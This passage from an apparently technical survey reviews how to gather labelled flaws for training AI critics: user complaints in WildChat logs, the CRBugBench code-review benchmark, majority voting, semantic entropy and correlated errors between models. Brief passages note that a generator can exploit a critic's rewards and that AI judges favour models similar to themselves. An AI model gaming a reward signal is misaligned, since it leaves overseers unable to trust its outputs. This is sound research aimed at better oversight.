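Shi and colleagues built 20,281 pairs of better and worse answers. In one version of the data, the worse answer was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the better one from a summary of what the user wanted. Training on these pairs raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following. But training on a similar number of GPT-4 answers chosen without user feedback raised it to 32.5%. Another model, Qwen 2,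 scored slightly higher on the same test when trained on the data without user feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to questions from the logs and trained two small models on those answers. With WildChat data, training on answers that took account of users' complaints led to higher scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, than training on fresh answers to random questions. It led to lower scores on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more detailed. Mistral-7B scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on the answers that used complaints and 56.2 after training on the answers to random questions. The researchers suggest that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

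Peng and colleagues come closer to training a critic. They trained a reward model on about 186,000 WildChat answers, each labelled with the user's apparent satisfaction, but it returned a score rather than a written critique. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more polished wrong one. The best of the eight conventional reward models they compared it with scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a broader test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. Training on users' reactions may therefore make a critic less easily misled by good presentation, although it doesn't train the critic to explain what is wrong.

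Peng and colleagues also found that, among datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models.

### CRBugBench: bugs that reviewers caught

Software projects leave much better records than chats do. Reviewers attach their comments to particular lines of a pull request, and the project's history shows what happened next. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used these records to build CRBugBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI reviewers can find bugs that people found and fixed. They chose 106 popular, well-maintained GitHub projects in five groups of programming languages.

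The search for bugs that reviewers had caught before a change was merged started with 1,436,120 review threads. A program removed comments that were very short, came from bots or the author of the change, concerned files other than source code, or had been rejected, which left 472,039 threads. Sampling up to 90 threads per project, spread over the project's history, reduced these to 8,639. A language model then discarded comments about things like style, naming and tests, along with concerns that the replies had cleared up, leaving 865 bugs.

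About one in ten sampled threads yielded a bug. At that rate, all 472,039 threads would contain roughly 47,000 bugs. This is a rough guess, because the sample gave small projects as much weight as large ones, but it suggests that review threads could supply far more examples than the benchmark needed.

### Tracing a fix to its cause

Some bugs become apparent only after a change has been merged. To find them, Yang, He and colleagues worked backwards from the fixes. For example, in the export code described earlier, one of the agent's first 50 lines joins an order's details with commas. A month later, another user reports that the columns shift whenever a product's name contains a comma. A programmer replaces the line with code that puts quotation marks around each name.

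The developer looks at which lines the fix replaced and uses the "blame" command in Git, the software that stores the project's history, to find the commit that last changed them. This method, known as SZZ, returns the commit from the agent's first segment, which leads to the pull request and the original task. The bug report provides the description of the flaw.

SZZ makes mistakes. If someone had renamed a variable on the faulty line in the meantime, Git would return the renaming, which did not cause the bug. And if a fix only adds lines, such as a missing check, there is no replaced line to trace. The CRBugBench pipeline therefore has several checks:

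| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a title or label that suggests a fix | 195,075 |
| Fixes linked to a bug report of at least 80 characters | 57,725 |
| Fixes sampled, up to 200 per project, that a model judged to concern real bugs | 10,784 |
| Fixes traced to an earlier pull request | 8,846 |
| The 12 strongest links per project | 1,168 |
| Links where a model agreed that the earlier change had introduced the bug | 736 |
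| Links with a clear bug report that matched the fix | 689 |

Claude Opus 4.8 checked the 1,168 strongest links and rejected 37% of them. A developer who relied on SZZ alone would probably blame many bugs on changes that did not cause them.

The researchers also checked 40 bugs from the finished pipeline by hand. They counted a bug as valid if it was a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the available information. They accepted 37, or 92.5%. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be between 80% and 97%.

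The tasks date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote much of the code before coding agents existed. The bugs are natural, but many are human errors, which may differ from a generator's. The method doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so a developer could apply it to pull requests written by agents. The OpenHands records that Wang and colleagues used are well suited to this because they already link commits to the agent's work. METR's set of 296 patches by five models is small, but it includes the maintainers' verdicts. Later fixes will be scarcer for recent agent-written code, because users have had less time to find its bugs.

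### How many of the bugs a critic can find

The final benchmark has 500 bugs from each route. The reviewer being tested can explore the project as it stood at the time but can't see its later history. It then lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any finding matches the known bug.

The best reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Its first five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had caught afterwards. The lower figure makes sense, since the original reviewers had missed those bugs too. Testing a critic only on bugs from review comments would therefore overstate its ability to find bugs.

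These figures measure only recall. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and neither this benchmark nor OpenAI's test on known issues can assess findings that match no recorded bug.

When reviewing code, the six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but correctly described the bug in 56.2%. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what it was supposed to do. Critics trained on such cases could learn to check the code against the author's claims.

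Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private projects at a large company. One possible reason is that the models had seen some of the public projects during training. Another reason is that only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. A collection drawn only from open-source projects would therefore contain too few bugs that require knowledge of the rest of the project.

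### When an author acts on a comment

Once a developer has released a critic, users' responses to its comments become a source of labels. The code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

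It is tempting to treat 46% as the reviewer's precision and each resulting change as proof of a bug. But the same percentage can arise in very different ways. Suppose the reviewer makes 100 comments:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments | 60 | 40 |
| Correct comments that authors act on | 40 | 34 |
| Mistaken comments that authors act on | 6 | 12 |
| Total that authors act on | 46 | 46 |
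| Acted-on comments that are correct | 87% | 74% |
| Ignored comments that are correct | 37% | 11% |

Authors act on 46 comments in both cases, although reviewer A is right far more often. If the developer labels every ignored comment as a false alarm, they mislabel 20 of reviewer A's 54.

A code author may act on a mistaken review comment because making a harmless change is quicker than arguing, and Yang, He and colleagues note that people accept some unhelpful review comments for social reasons. A review comment can also lead to a reasonable change without pointing to a bug, for example if it suggests a clearer name. An author may also agree with a review comment but decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

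A code change is even weaker evidence that a review comment was right when a coding agent made the change. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes an OpenHands feature that reads review comments, changes the code and repeats the process until the checks pass, after which a person looks at the result. If an agent acts on every comment, its changes don't show which comments were right.

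OpenHands defines the precision of its review bot as the share of the bot's suggestions that pull request authors adopt. It also counts a pull request with no suggestions as perfect precision, which rewards the bot for making none even when the code has a bug. This metric may reasonably measure whether programmers find the bot useful, but it doesn't measure whether its suggestions are correct.

A test that the old code fails and the new code passes is stronger evidence, provided that the task required the behaviour it checks.

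### Complaints about sound answers

Users sometimes object to an answer because it is unwelcome, most clearly when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a second model check whether complaints about refusals were justified, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset.

Without this small correction, the reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on questions where refusing was the right response, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless questions where the right response was to help. The reward model had apparently learned to prefer an answer to a refusal in almost all cases, because the wrong labels all ranked an answer above a refusal.

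Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users thank a model for harmful answers to encourage it to continue. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers they examined and were about as common after complaints as after praise. So most complaints are about something other than refusals, but a developer still needs to check those about refusals separately.

### Failures that nobody reports

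Most users who receive a flawed answer don't say so. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. The model labeled 62,557 of them as having failed in some way. In 79% of these, the user gave no clear sign of a problem. In 12%, the failure was visible in what the user wrote, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

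The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain in the chat. Among conversations with several user messages, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a better estimate of how often users who keep talking to the model don't complain about a failure.

These estimates also depend on the model's judgement. Two models agreed on which conversations had failed with a kappa of 0.84 when both worked from the same list of signals extracted from each conversation, but 0.62 when they read the conversations themselves. Their higher agreement with a shared list doesn't mean the list was right. In the most common kind of invisible failure, the user left abruptly, but a satisfied user may do the same.

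An older dataset with human labels shows a similar pattern. Annotators had marked 48 errors in a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 cases of negative feedback. Users therefore let at least three quarters of the errors pass without comment.

Some users who don't report a flaw have noticed it and given up, while others can't see it. Potts and Sudhof describe conversations in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence, often with convincing sources and details, and the user accepts it. Someone who asks a medical question because they don't know the answer can't easily tell, or report, that the answer is wrong. Yet people need a critic most for flaws like these. Extracting complaints more accurately won't help a developer find them, so an expert or some other independent check has to examine answers that users accepted.

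Users seem to file bug reports about the models themselves mainly when they can't get a model to run, so these reports contain few examples of plausible but wrong answers. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,302 issues about three families of open models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen). A keyword search and two rounds of manual review narrowed these to 705 confirmed failures. In 61.1% of the failures, the program crashed, usually because of problems such as incompatible software or too little memory. Only 239, or 33.9%, involved incorrect behaviour such as endless repetition, and some of those came from faults in the software that converts text for the model.

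### Privacy and consent

Developers can't freely use every conversation in which a flaw appears. WildChat users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for the public release of their conversations, with identifying details removed. People with confidential legal, medical or business questions are probably less likely to accept such terms, so a public collection will contain fewer of the flaws that arise in answers to those questions. Removing identifying details can also remove the evidence of a flaw. If the generator confused two people's names, for instance, a critic can't learn to spot the mistake once both names are gone.

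Private code raises the same problem. Yang, He and colleagues released the open-source part of CRBugBench but not the 800 tasks from the company's projects, which were harder.

Because few people can share recent conversations, public research relies on old ones. WildChat's conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To estimate how newer models fail, Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original questions to four models from 2025 and 2026. The newer models failed much less often, but no users reacted to the new answers, so the experiment can't show which of the remaining failures users would have noticed. Only companies with current users have that information, and they can use it only in ways those users have agreed to.

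## When does disagreement between samples reveal an error?

If a generator answers the same question twice and the answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. A developer can therefore look for errors without tests, an answer key or user complaints. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, and comparing answers won't catch a mistake that the generator makes every time.

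Developers can send conflicting outputs to a checker, such as an expert or a stronger model, to find out which are wrong, or they can treat the most common answer as correct and label the others flawed. The second method needs no checker, but when the most common answer is wrong, it accepts that answer and labels any correct ones flawed. The first method would still have sent those outputs to a checker.

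### Seven answers to one question

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) popularized majority voting as a way to improve answers, rather than to find errors. The developer prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several solutions, and picks the most common final answer. To make training data for a critic, the developer then labels solutions that reach that answer as sound and the rest as flawed.

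Suppose a generator writes seven independent solutions to a problem. Each has a 70% chance of being right, and all the wrong ones give the same answer. The majority is right if at least four solutions are right, which happens 87% of the time. On a harder problem, each solution has only a 20% chance of being right, and the wrong ones again share one answer. The majority is then wrong 97% of the time, and whenever it is wrong, a developer who treats the majority answer as correct labels every solution incorrectly.

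| | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each solution is right | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that the seven solutions disagree | 92% | 79% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 87% | 3% |
| Share of "flawed" labels that fall on correct solutions | 18% | 93% |

Even on the easier problem, where the majority is wrong only 13% of the time, 18% of the "flawed" labels are wrong. The label error rate is higher because wrong majorities are usually narrow, which leaves more solutions in the minority to mislabel.

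A checker would do much better on the harder problem. The seven solutions disagree 79% of the time, so the checker would usually receive the problem with at least one correct solution among the seven.

The vote fails on the harder problem because the wrong solutions agree with one another. If every wrong solution gave a different answer, two correct solutions would win the vote, and even at 20% accuracy there would be at least two 42% of the time. In the remaining cases, no answer would occur twice, and the developer could set the problem aside.

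More samples help only when the right answer is already the most likely one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by drawing too few samples from errors that would remain with any number of them. With 21 solutions instead of seven, the majority would be right 97% of the time on the easier problem but wrong 99.9% of the time on the harder one. Real problems of the harder type are common in difficult benchmarks. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

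### Comparing statements and meanings

A program can easily compare two numbers, but two paragraphs about the same person will differ in wording even when both are accurate. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, dealt with this by checking one sentence at a time. In the version that uses a language model for the comparison, the steps are:

1. The generator writes the answer to be checked.
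2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, with a setting that makes them more varied.
3. For each sentence of the first answer, a model says whether each of the 20 samples supports it.
4. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average.

If 14 of the 20 samples don't support a sentence and the other six do, its score is 0.7. A high score suggests that the generator made the statement up. Because each sentence has its own score, the method also roughly locates the flaw, which a vote over final answers can't do.

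Manakul and colleagues tested whether disagreement between samples reveals errors, using 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly inaccurate, probably far more than a current model would get wrong on the same subjects. The method also takes a lot of computation. Each passage requires 20 extra samples, and comparing each of its sentences (eight on average) with every sample takes about 160 comparisons.

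Semantic entropy measures how much a set of answers varies in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and had a model group them. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together when the question asks for the capital of France. In the simpler version of the method, the score depends only on the share of answers in each group, written p(c) for group c:

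semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

If seven answers to a question all mean the same thing, their entropy is 0. If they split by meaning into groups of four, two and one, it is 0.96, and if all seven differ, it is 1.95. A developer would send the questions whose answers have the highest entropy to a checker.

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" gives the example of a medical question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Asked the same question repeatedly, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and sometimes answers G12D. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it averaged an AUROC of 0.79. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy score than a randomly chosen right one, and guessing would give 0.5.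 Entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.69.

### Running programs against each other

Code is easier to compare than prose because a developer can run it. For example, when both lists are [6, 8, 1], the six attempts at finding common elements from the discussion of unit tests behave differently. ChatGPT's function and its copy with renamed variables return [8, 1, 6]. The correct function and the one that keeps repeated elements return [1, 6, 8]. The other two crash or never finish.

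The results expose a problem without any hidden test, but a vote would tie between the right and the wrong output. A checker can break the tie without reviewing six programs, because the task asks for a sorted list and [8, 1, 6] is not sorted. The reference flaw can include the input that separated the programs. Exposing the function that keeps repeats would require a different input, with a repeated element.

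Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out what such disagreements imply about a generator's errors. Two programs can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong there. The chance of a difference therefore can't exceed the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong:

chance that two programs differ ≤ 2 × chance that one program is wrong

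Sixteen models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote ten programs per task for HumanEval and a hand-checked version of MBPP. Pairs of programs then ran on 1,000 generated inputs. On MBPP, two programs gave different outputs 12% of the time on average. At least one output in each differing pair must be wrong, so at least 6% of outputs had to be wrong. Comparison with the official solutions put the true figure at 30%, so most of the error did not show up as disagreement.

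The method works better for finding tasks with errors than for estimating how many errors there are. Of the tasks where the official solution revealed some wrong output, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. But on the MBPP tasks where the programs never disagreed, 19% of outputs were wrong, so a developer who labels agreeing programs correct would mislabel many of them.

Better detection requires more programs, and their cost rises faster than the detection rate. These are the figures for GPT-4o on all 426 MBPP tasks:

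| Programs per task | Cost of generating them | Faulty tasks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% |
| 5 | $4.40 | 64% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% |
| 25 | $22.03 | 77% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% |

Going from two programs to ten costs about $7 and raises detection by 33 percentage points, while going from ten to 50 costs another $35 and adds only nine points. More varied sampling is a cheaper way to get a similar gain. When Valentin and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls this variety, from 0.2 to 1, detection rose from 54% to 81% with only ten programs per task. The more varied programs may also contain more errors. This is not a problem for someone collecting errors, but it would make the collection less representative of the generator's normal output.

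Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, used 100 programs per task and at most 20 shared inputs, about half of them edge cases such as zero or an empty list. Two programs that crash with the same type of error count as agreeing, but two that time out don't, since one may be stuck in a loop and the other merely slow. They calculated an entropy for the whole set of programs from the share of inputs on which each pair agrees. The entropy separated solved from unsolved tasks with an AUROC above 0.85 on several benchmarks. However, they counted a task as solved if even one of the 100 programs passed its tests, so this result is better evidence of which tasks are beyond the model than of which programs are flawed. The experiment took roughly 500,000 calls to commercial models.

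### When more than one answer is acceptable

All of these methods assume that a question has one right answer. Valentin and colleagues say that their method never raises a false alarm, but the proof relies on each task having a single correct behaviour. If a task allows more than one correct behaviour, two programs can differ without either being wrong. Dong's ratings suggest that such cases may be common among the apparent errors on these two benchmarks.

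Correct answers to factual questions can also differ between samples. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. Their method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted an error.

Longer answers can also differ because they cover different topics, such as a person's schooling in one biography and their family in another. The version of SelfCheckGPT described above checks only whether a sample supports a sentence, so a true sentence gets a bad score if the other samples don't mention its subject. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in a test on biographies of 21 people. They had a model split each biography into separate claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The generator then answered each question three more times, so that all the answers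 concerned the same fact.

For a short story or a piece of advice, there may be no single question on which to compare samples. Two good stories will differ in almost everything, so counting votes between them makes no sense. *RTLC* (2026), a paper on using models as judges, points out that voting requires a small set of possible answers. Its method has a model read all the candidate judgments, with their reasoning, and write a final one. On the 24 questions where this model disagreed with the majority, it was right 18 times. That is a small sample, but it suggests that a checker can learn more from conflicting samples by reading their arguments than by counting votes.

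### Errors that every sample repeats

A generator that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors on science and trivia questions. They sampled 15 answers in addition to the model's main one, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 were the same wrong answer, regardless of wording.

Semantic entropy did not reliably detect errors that stayed the same across samples. Its AUROC for these errors was between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. AUROC can fall below 0.5 because a wrong answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little and are therefore ranked as more likely to be wrong.

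Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If newer generators follow this pattern, comparing samples will reveal a shrinking share of their errors. A critic trained on errors found this way will get many examples of occasional mistakes but few of mistakes that the generator repeats across samples.

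### Does a different model help?

A second model may not make the same errors as the first. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore reveal most of the errors that can't be found by comparing Qwen's own samples.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

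These results are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a second model is wrong on 30% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. Comparing the two models' answers will then miss 18% of the first model's errors. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, so two models are more likely to pick the same one by chance than in free text.

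Accurate models naturally agree often, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this when they measured similarity:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they give the same answer to 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 would mean that they agree only as often as would be expected from their accuracy. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each option.

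Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they compared only models from different developers. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before, so it can't show how similar current models' errors are in code or prose.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models, suggests that shared errors remain a problem. On questions that several models got wrong, the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so using the vote as the label would mislabel about one question in six. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a developer who sent every disputed question to a lawyer would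 miss very few of the models' errors, though the lawyer might have to review many questions.

Shared errors also distort comparisons between generators when one model acts as judge and its answers are treated as correct. Kim and colleagues tested this by marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because some of their mistakes matched the judge's. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where the judge was mistaken. A critic trained on such labels would learn to overlook the judge's mistakes and to object to correct answers that differ from the judge's.

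Judges that read free-text answers show a similar bias. In Goel and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. All nine judges tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so a developer who wants an independent check should measure how often two models share errors on questions with known answers.

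### Training on agreement

Most experiments with majority labels train generators. The generator answers a question many times and receives a reward for each answer that matches the majority. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains that when the majority is wrong, correct answers receive no reward and the wrong answer becomes more common. The next vote is even more one-sided. The same could happen in a system that repeatedly trains a critic on majority labels and uses that critic to train the generator.

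*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to prevent this with a second copy of the model, trained to avoid the answers the first copy gives most often. It scores each answer by 2pq / (p + q), where p and q are the answer's shares of the two copies' samples. Suppose a wrong answer makes up 60% of the first copy's samples but only 10% of the second's, while the right answer makes up 30% and 40%. The wrong answer scores 0.17 and the right one 0.34, so the method selects the right answer, although a vote among the first copy's samples would select the wrong one. But this depends on the extra training suppressing wrong answers more than right ones, which the paper's proof assumes.

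Majority labels often work better than their error rate suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation based on measurements of five models. When the researchers flipped up to 30% of correct labels at random, training still pushed the generator in the same direction, because the errors cancelled out across questions. This was no longer true when they flipped the same share of labels by a common rule. The errors of majority voting behaved like random ones, though generators trained on true labels still ended up more accurate. If critics respond similarly, scattered label errors would do limited harm, but if most samples made the same mistake on a whole class of problems, the critic would learn to reject the correct solutions to those problems.

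A few projects have trained critics or reward models on labels derived from agreement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) chose labels that a model found consistent with one another, instead of counting votes on each question. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 5,000 examples labelled this way beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. With thousands of human labels, the reward model trained on them was still slightly worse for Haiku but better for Sonnet.

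*ScalePRM* (2025) trained a critic that judges each step of a maths solution. Qwen2.5-14B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a larger model checked every step several times without seeing the right answer. The combined verdicts became the training labels. A generator trained with the critic's verdicts as rewards averaged 47.4% on mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for matching the true answers. The critic gave feedback on every step, while the answer key covered only the final answer, so the higher score doesn't mean that the labels were more accurate than the key. *ScalePRM* also notes that a generator can learn to exploit the critic's rewards.

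*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise trained step-by-step critics without human labels or an answer key, by having a model judge several solutions together. These critics were competitive with ones trained on experts' labels at choosing between solutions and supplying rewards. They did not always locate the wrong step correctly, so they are good enough for scoring solutions but not for explaining the mistakes in them.

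## How does a flawed output become a training example?

A failed test, a wrong answer or a contradiction between samples tells a developer that an output may be flawed. To train a critic that explains mistakes, the developer also needs the flaw's location, an explanation of why it is wrong, and a reference description of the flaw to check critiques against. People can write these, a stronger model can draft them, and a program can derive parts of them from a test or a repair. Some training methods avoid the need for written explanations by rewarding results that a program can check, but a critic can then earn the reward without finding the flaw.

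### A complete example

ChatGPT's function for finding the common elements of two lists shows what a complete training example contains.

| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Return the common elements, sorted and without repeats | The benchmark |
| Output | ChatGPT's three lines of code | The generator |
| Verdict | Flawed | A hidden test |
| Location | The last line | Comparison with a sound solution |
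| Reason | Turning the sorted list into a set loses the order | A person or a stronger model |
| Evidence | Two copies of [6, 8, 1] give [8, 1, 6] | The hidden test |

The last three rows make up the reference flaw. A developer can train the critic to write this description (supervised fine-tuning) or use it to judge critiques the critic writes in its own words.

A useful reference flaw describes the fault and its effect without requiring a particular fix. "The function returns wrong results" would match almost any complaint, while "The last line should be `return common_elements`" might lead a rater to reject a critique that found the same fault but suggested sorting the list again.

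If an output has two flaws, the developer needs to record both as reference flaws. Otherwise, a critic that reports the unrecorded flaw will appear to have raised a false alarm. OpenAI's contractors rated critiques separately on each bug they had inserted.

### Writing the reference flaw

Someone who already knows what is wrong, as OpenAI's contractors did, can describe the flaw quickly. A writer describing a natural flaw first has to find it, which usually takes much longer than describing it.

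McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors typically rated critiques made from their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did. A developer should therefore have someone other than the description's writer compare critiques with the reference.

When an output fails a test, a program can write the evidence part of the reference. This part is accurate if the test is reliable, but it describes a symptom, not the cause.

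A repair can show where the cause is, as in the Django example from Tao and colleagues, in which the failing and passing patches differed in one condition. But many repairs also include unrelated changes, such as a renamed variable or a tidied loop. The developer can undo each change separately and rerun the test to see which one matters. Even then, the repair may be in a different place from the mistake. For example, sorting the result in the code that calls ChatGPT's function would make the program work, but a reference flaw based on that repair would point to the wrong place.

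A stronger model can locate and explain the flaw, and it does better when given the right answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 identified that a generator had taken a number from the gold medal column only when it was given the answer, Sweden. But the critic won't have the answer when it is used, so a reference explanation that says "the answer should be Sweden" would teach it to make claims it can't check. The explanation should rely only on what the critic can see, such as the column the number came from.

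The stronger model may also give a convincing explanation of the wrong fault. One check is to have another model repair only the fault described and then rerun the failed test. If the test still fails, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. A pass is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because the repairing model may have noticed and fixed the real fault on its own.

### OpenAI's critics without planted bugs

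OpenAI trained some critics only on comparisons between critiques of unmodified ChatGPT code. McAleese and colleagues report that these critics did much worse than those trained with inserted bugs, both on inserted bugs and on bugs that raters had caught in ChatGPT's answers. Missing reference flaws may explain this discouraging result. GPT-4 did the grading, using the same questions as the human evaluations. The paper gives no figures for the difference and no human ratings of these critics.

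McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement between the contractors rating critiques was the cause. The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, especially for low-rated code from ChatGPT's ordinary training data, where nobody had prepared a good description of the bug. They agreed much more often on code with an inserted bug and a reference description of it.

Such disagreement leaves a reward model with little to learn from. Suppose each rater independently picks the better critique with probability p. The chance that two raters agree is then:

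agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, but at 70% accuracy they agree on only 58%, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two sets of training data differed in more than one way:

| | With reference flaws | Without reference flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs | Most of CriticGPT's training data | No result reported |
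| ChatGPT's own bugs | Used only for testing | The critics that did much worse |

The weaker critics were trained on natural bugs instead of inserted ones and had no reference flaws, and many of the unmodified answers contained no serious bug. Any of these differences could have caused the poor results. The agreement figures don't identify the cause either, because the inserted bugs were more severe on average, which may have made them easier to agree about.

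To separate the causes, OpenAI would have had to train a critic on natural bugs that came with descriptions. The caught bugs had descriptions, but OpenAI used them for evaluation instead. The result is a good reason not to train on outputs without bug descriptions using raters' preferences alone, but it is not evidence that natural flaws are worse training material than planted ones.

### A table-reading critic trained on natural errors

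Yang and colleagues trained a critic on natural errors that did have labels. They began with questions from the training part of WTQ, the set of general questions about tables, and proceeded as follows:

1. Qwen3-8B answered the questions, and the researchers split each response wherever it contained the word "Wait", which usually introduces a second look.
2. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged whether each segment misquoted a value from the table or left one out.
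3. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, learned to imitate Sonnet's judgments on 2,000 segments, with a balance of flawed and sound ones.
4. The small model then judged 5,712 segments in reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched Sonnet's.

The imitation step was necessary because reinforcement learning by itself produced malformed answers, such as repeated verdict tags.

The researchers measured the critic with the F1 score, calculated as follows:

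F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critic in the invented batch of 100 programs has an F1 of 73%, from a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. Yang and colleagues' critic had an F1 of 78.16% on 3,600 segments from three generators and three sets of questions, up from 69.51% before training. Half of those segments were flawed, so a critic that called every segment flawed would have scored 67%, just below the untrained model.

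The trained critic also helped generators avoid errors. When it rejected a segment, the generator wrote a new one, making up to eight attempts. For Distill-Qwen-7B, this reduced the share of WTQ responses with a table-reading error from 46.04% to 30.59% and raised the share of correct answers from 49.47% to 54.01%.

For comparison, the researchers trained another critic on planted errors. A program swapped a value with one from another row or column, deleted a row the response had used, or removed an item from a list in the response. This critic improved on data similar to its training data but got worse on some less similar data.

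Yang and colleagues suggest that the critic learned peculiarities of the planted errors. Their selection method may have contributed, because they kept a planted error only if Qwen3-8B's final answer changed when it tried the question again. Almost half of that model's natural WTQ responses with table-reading errors still reached the right answer, so the planted set lacked a common kind of natural error.

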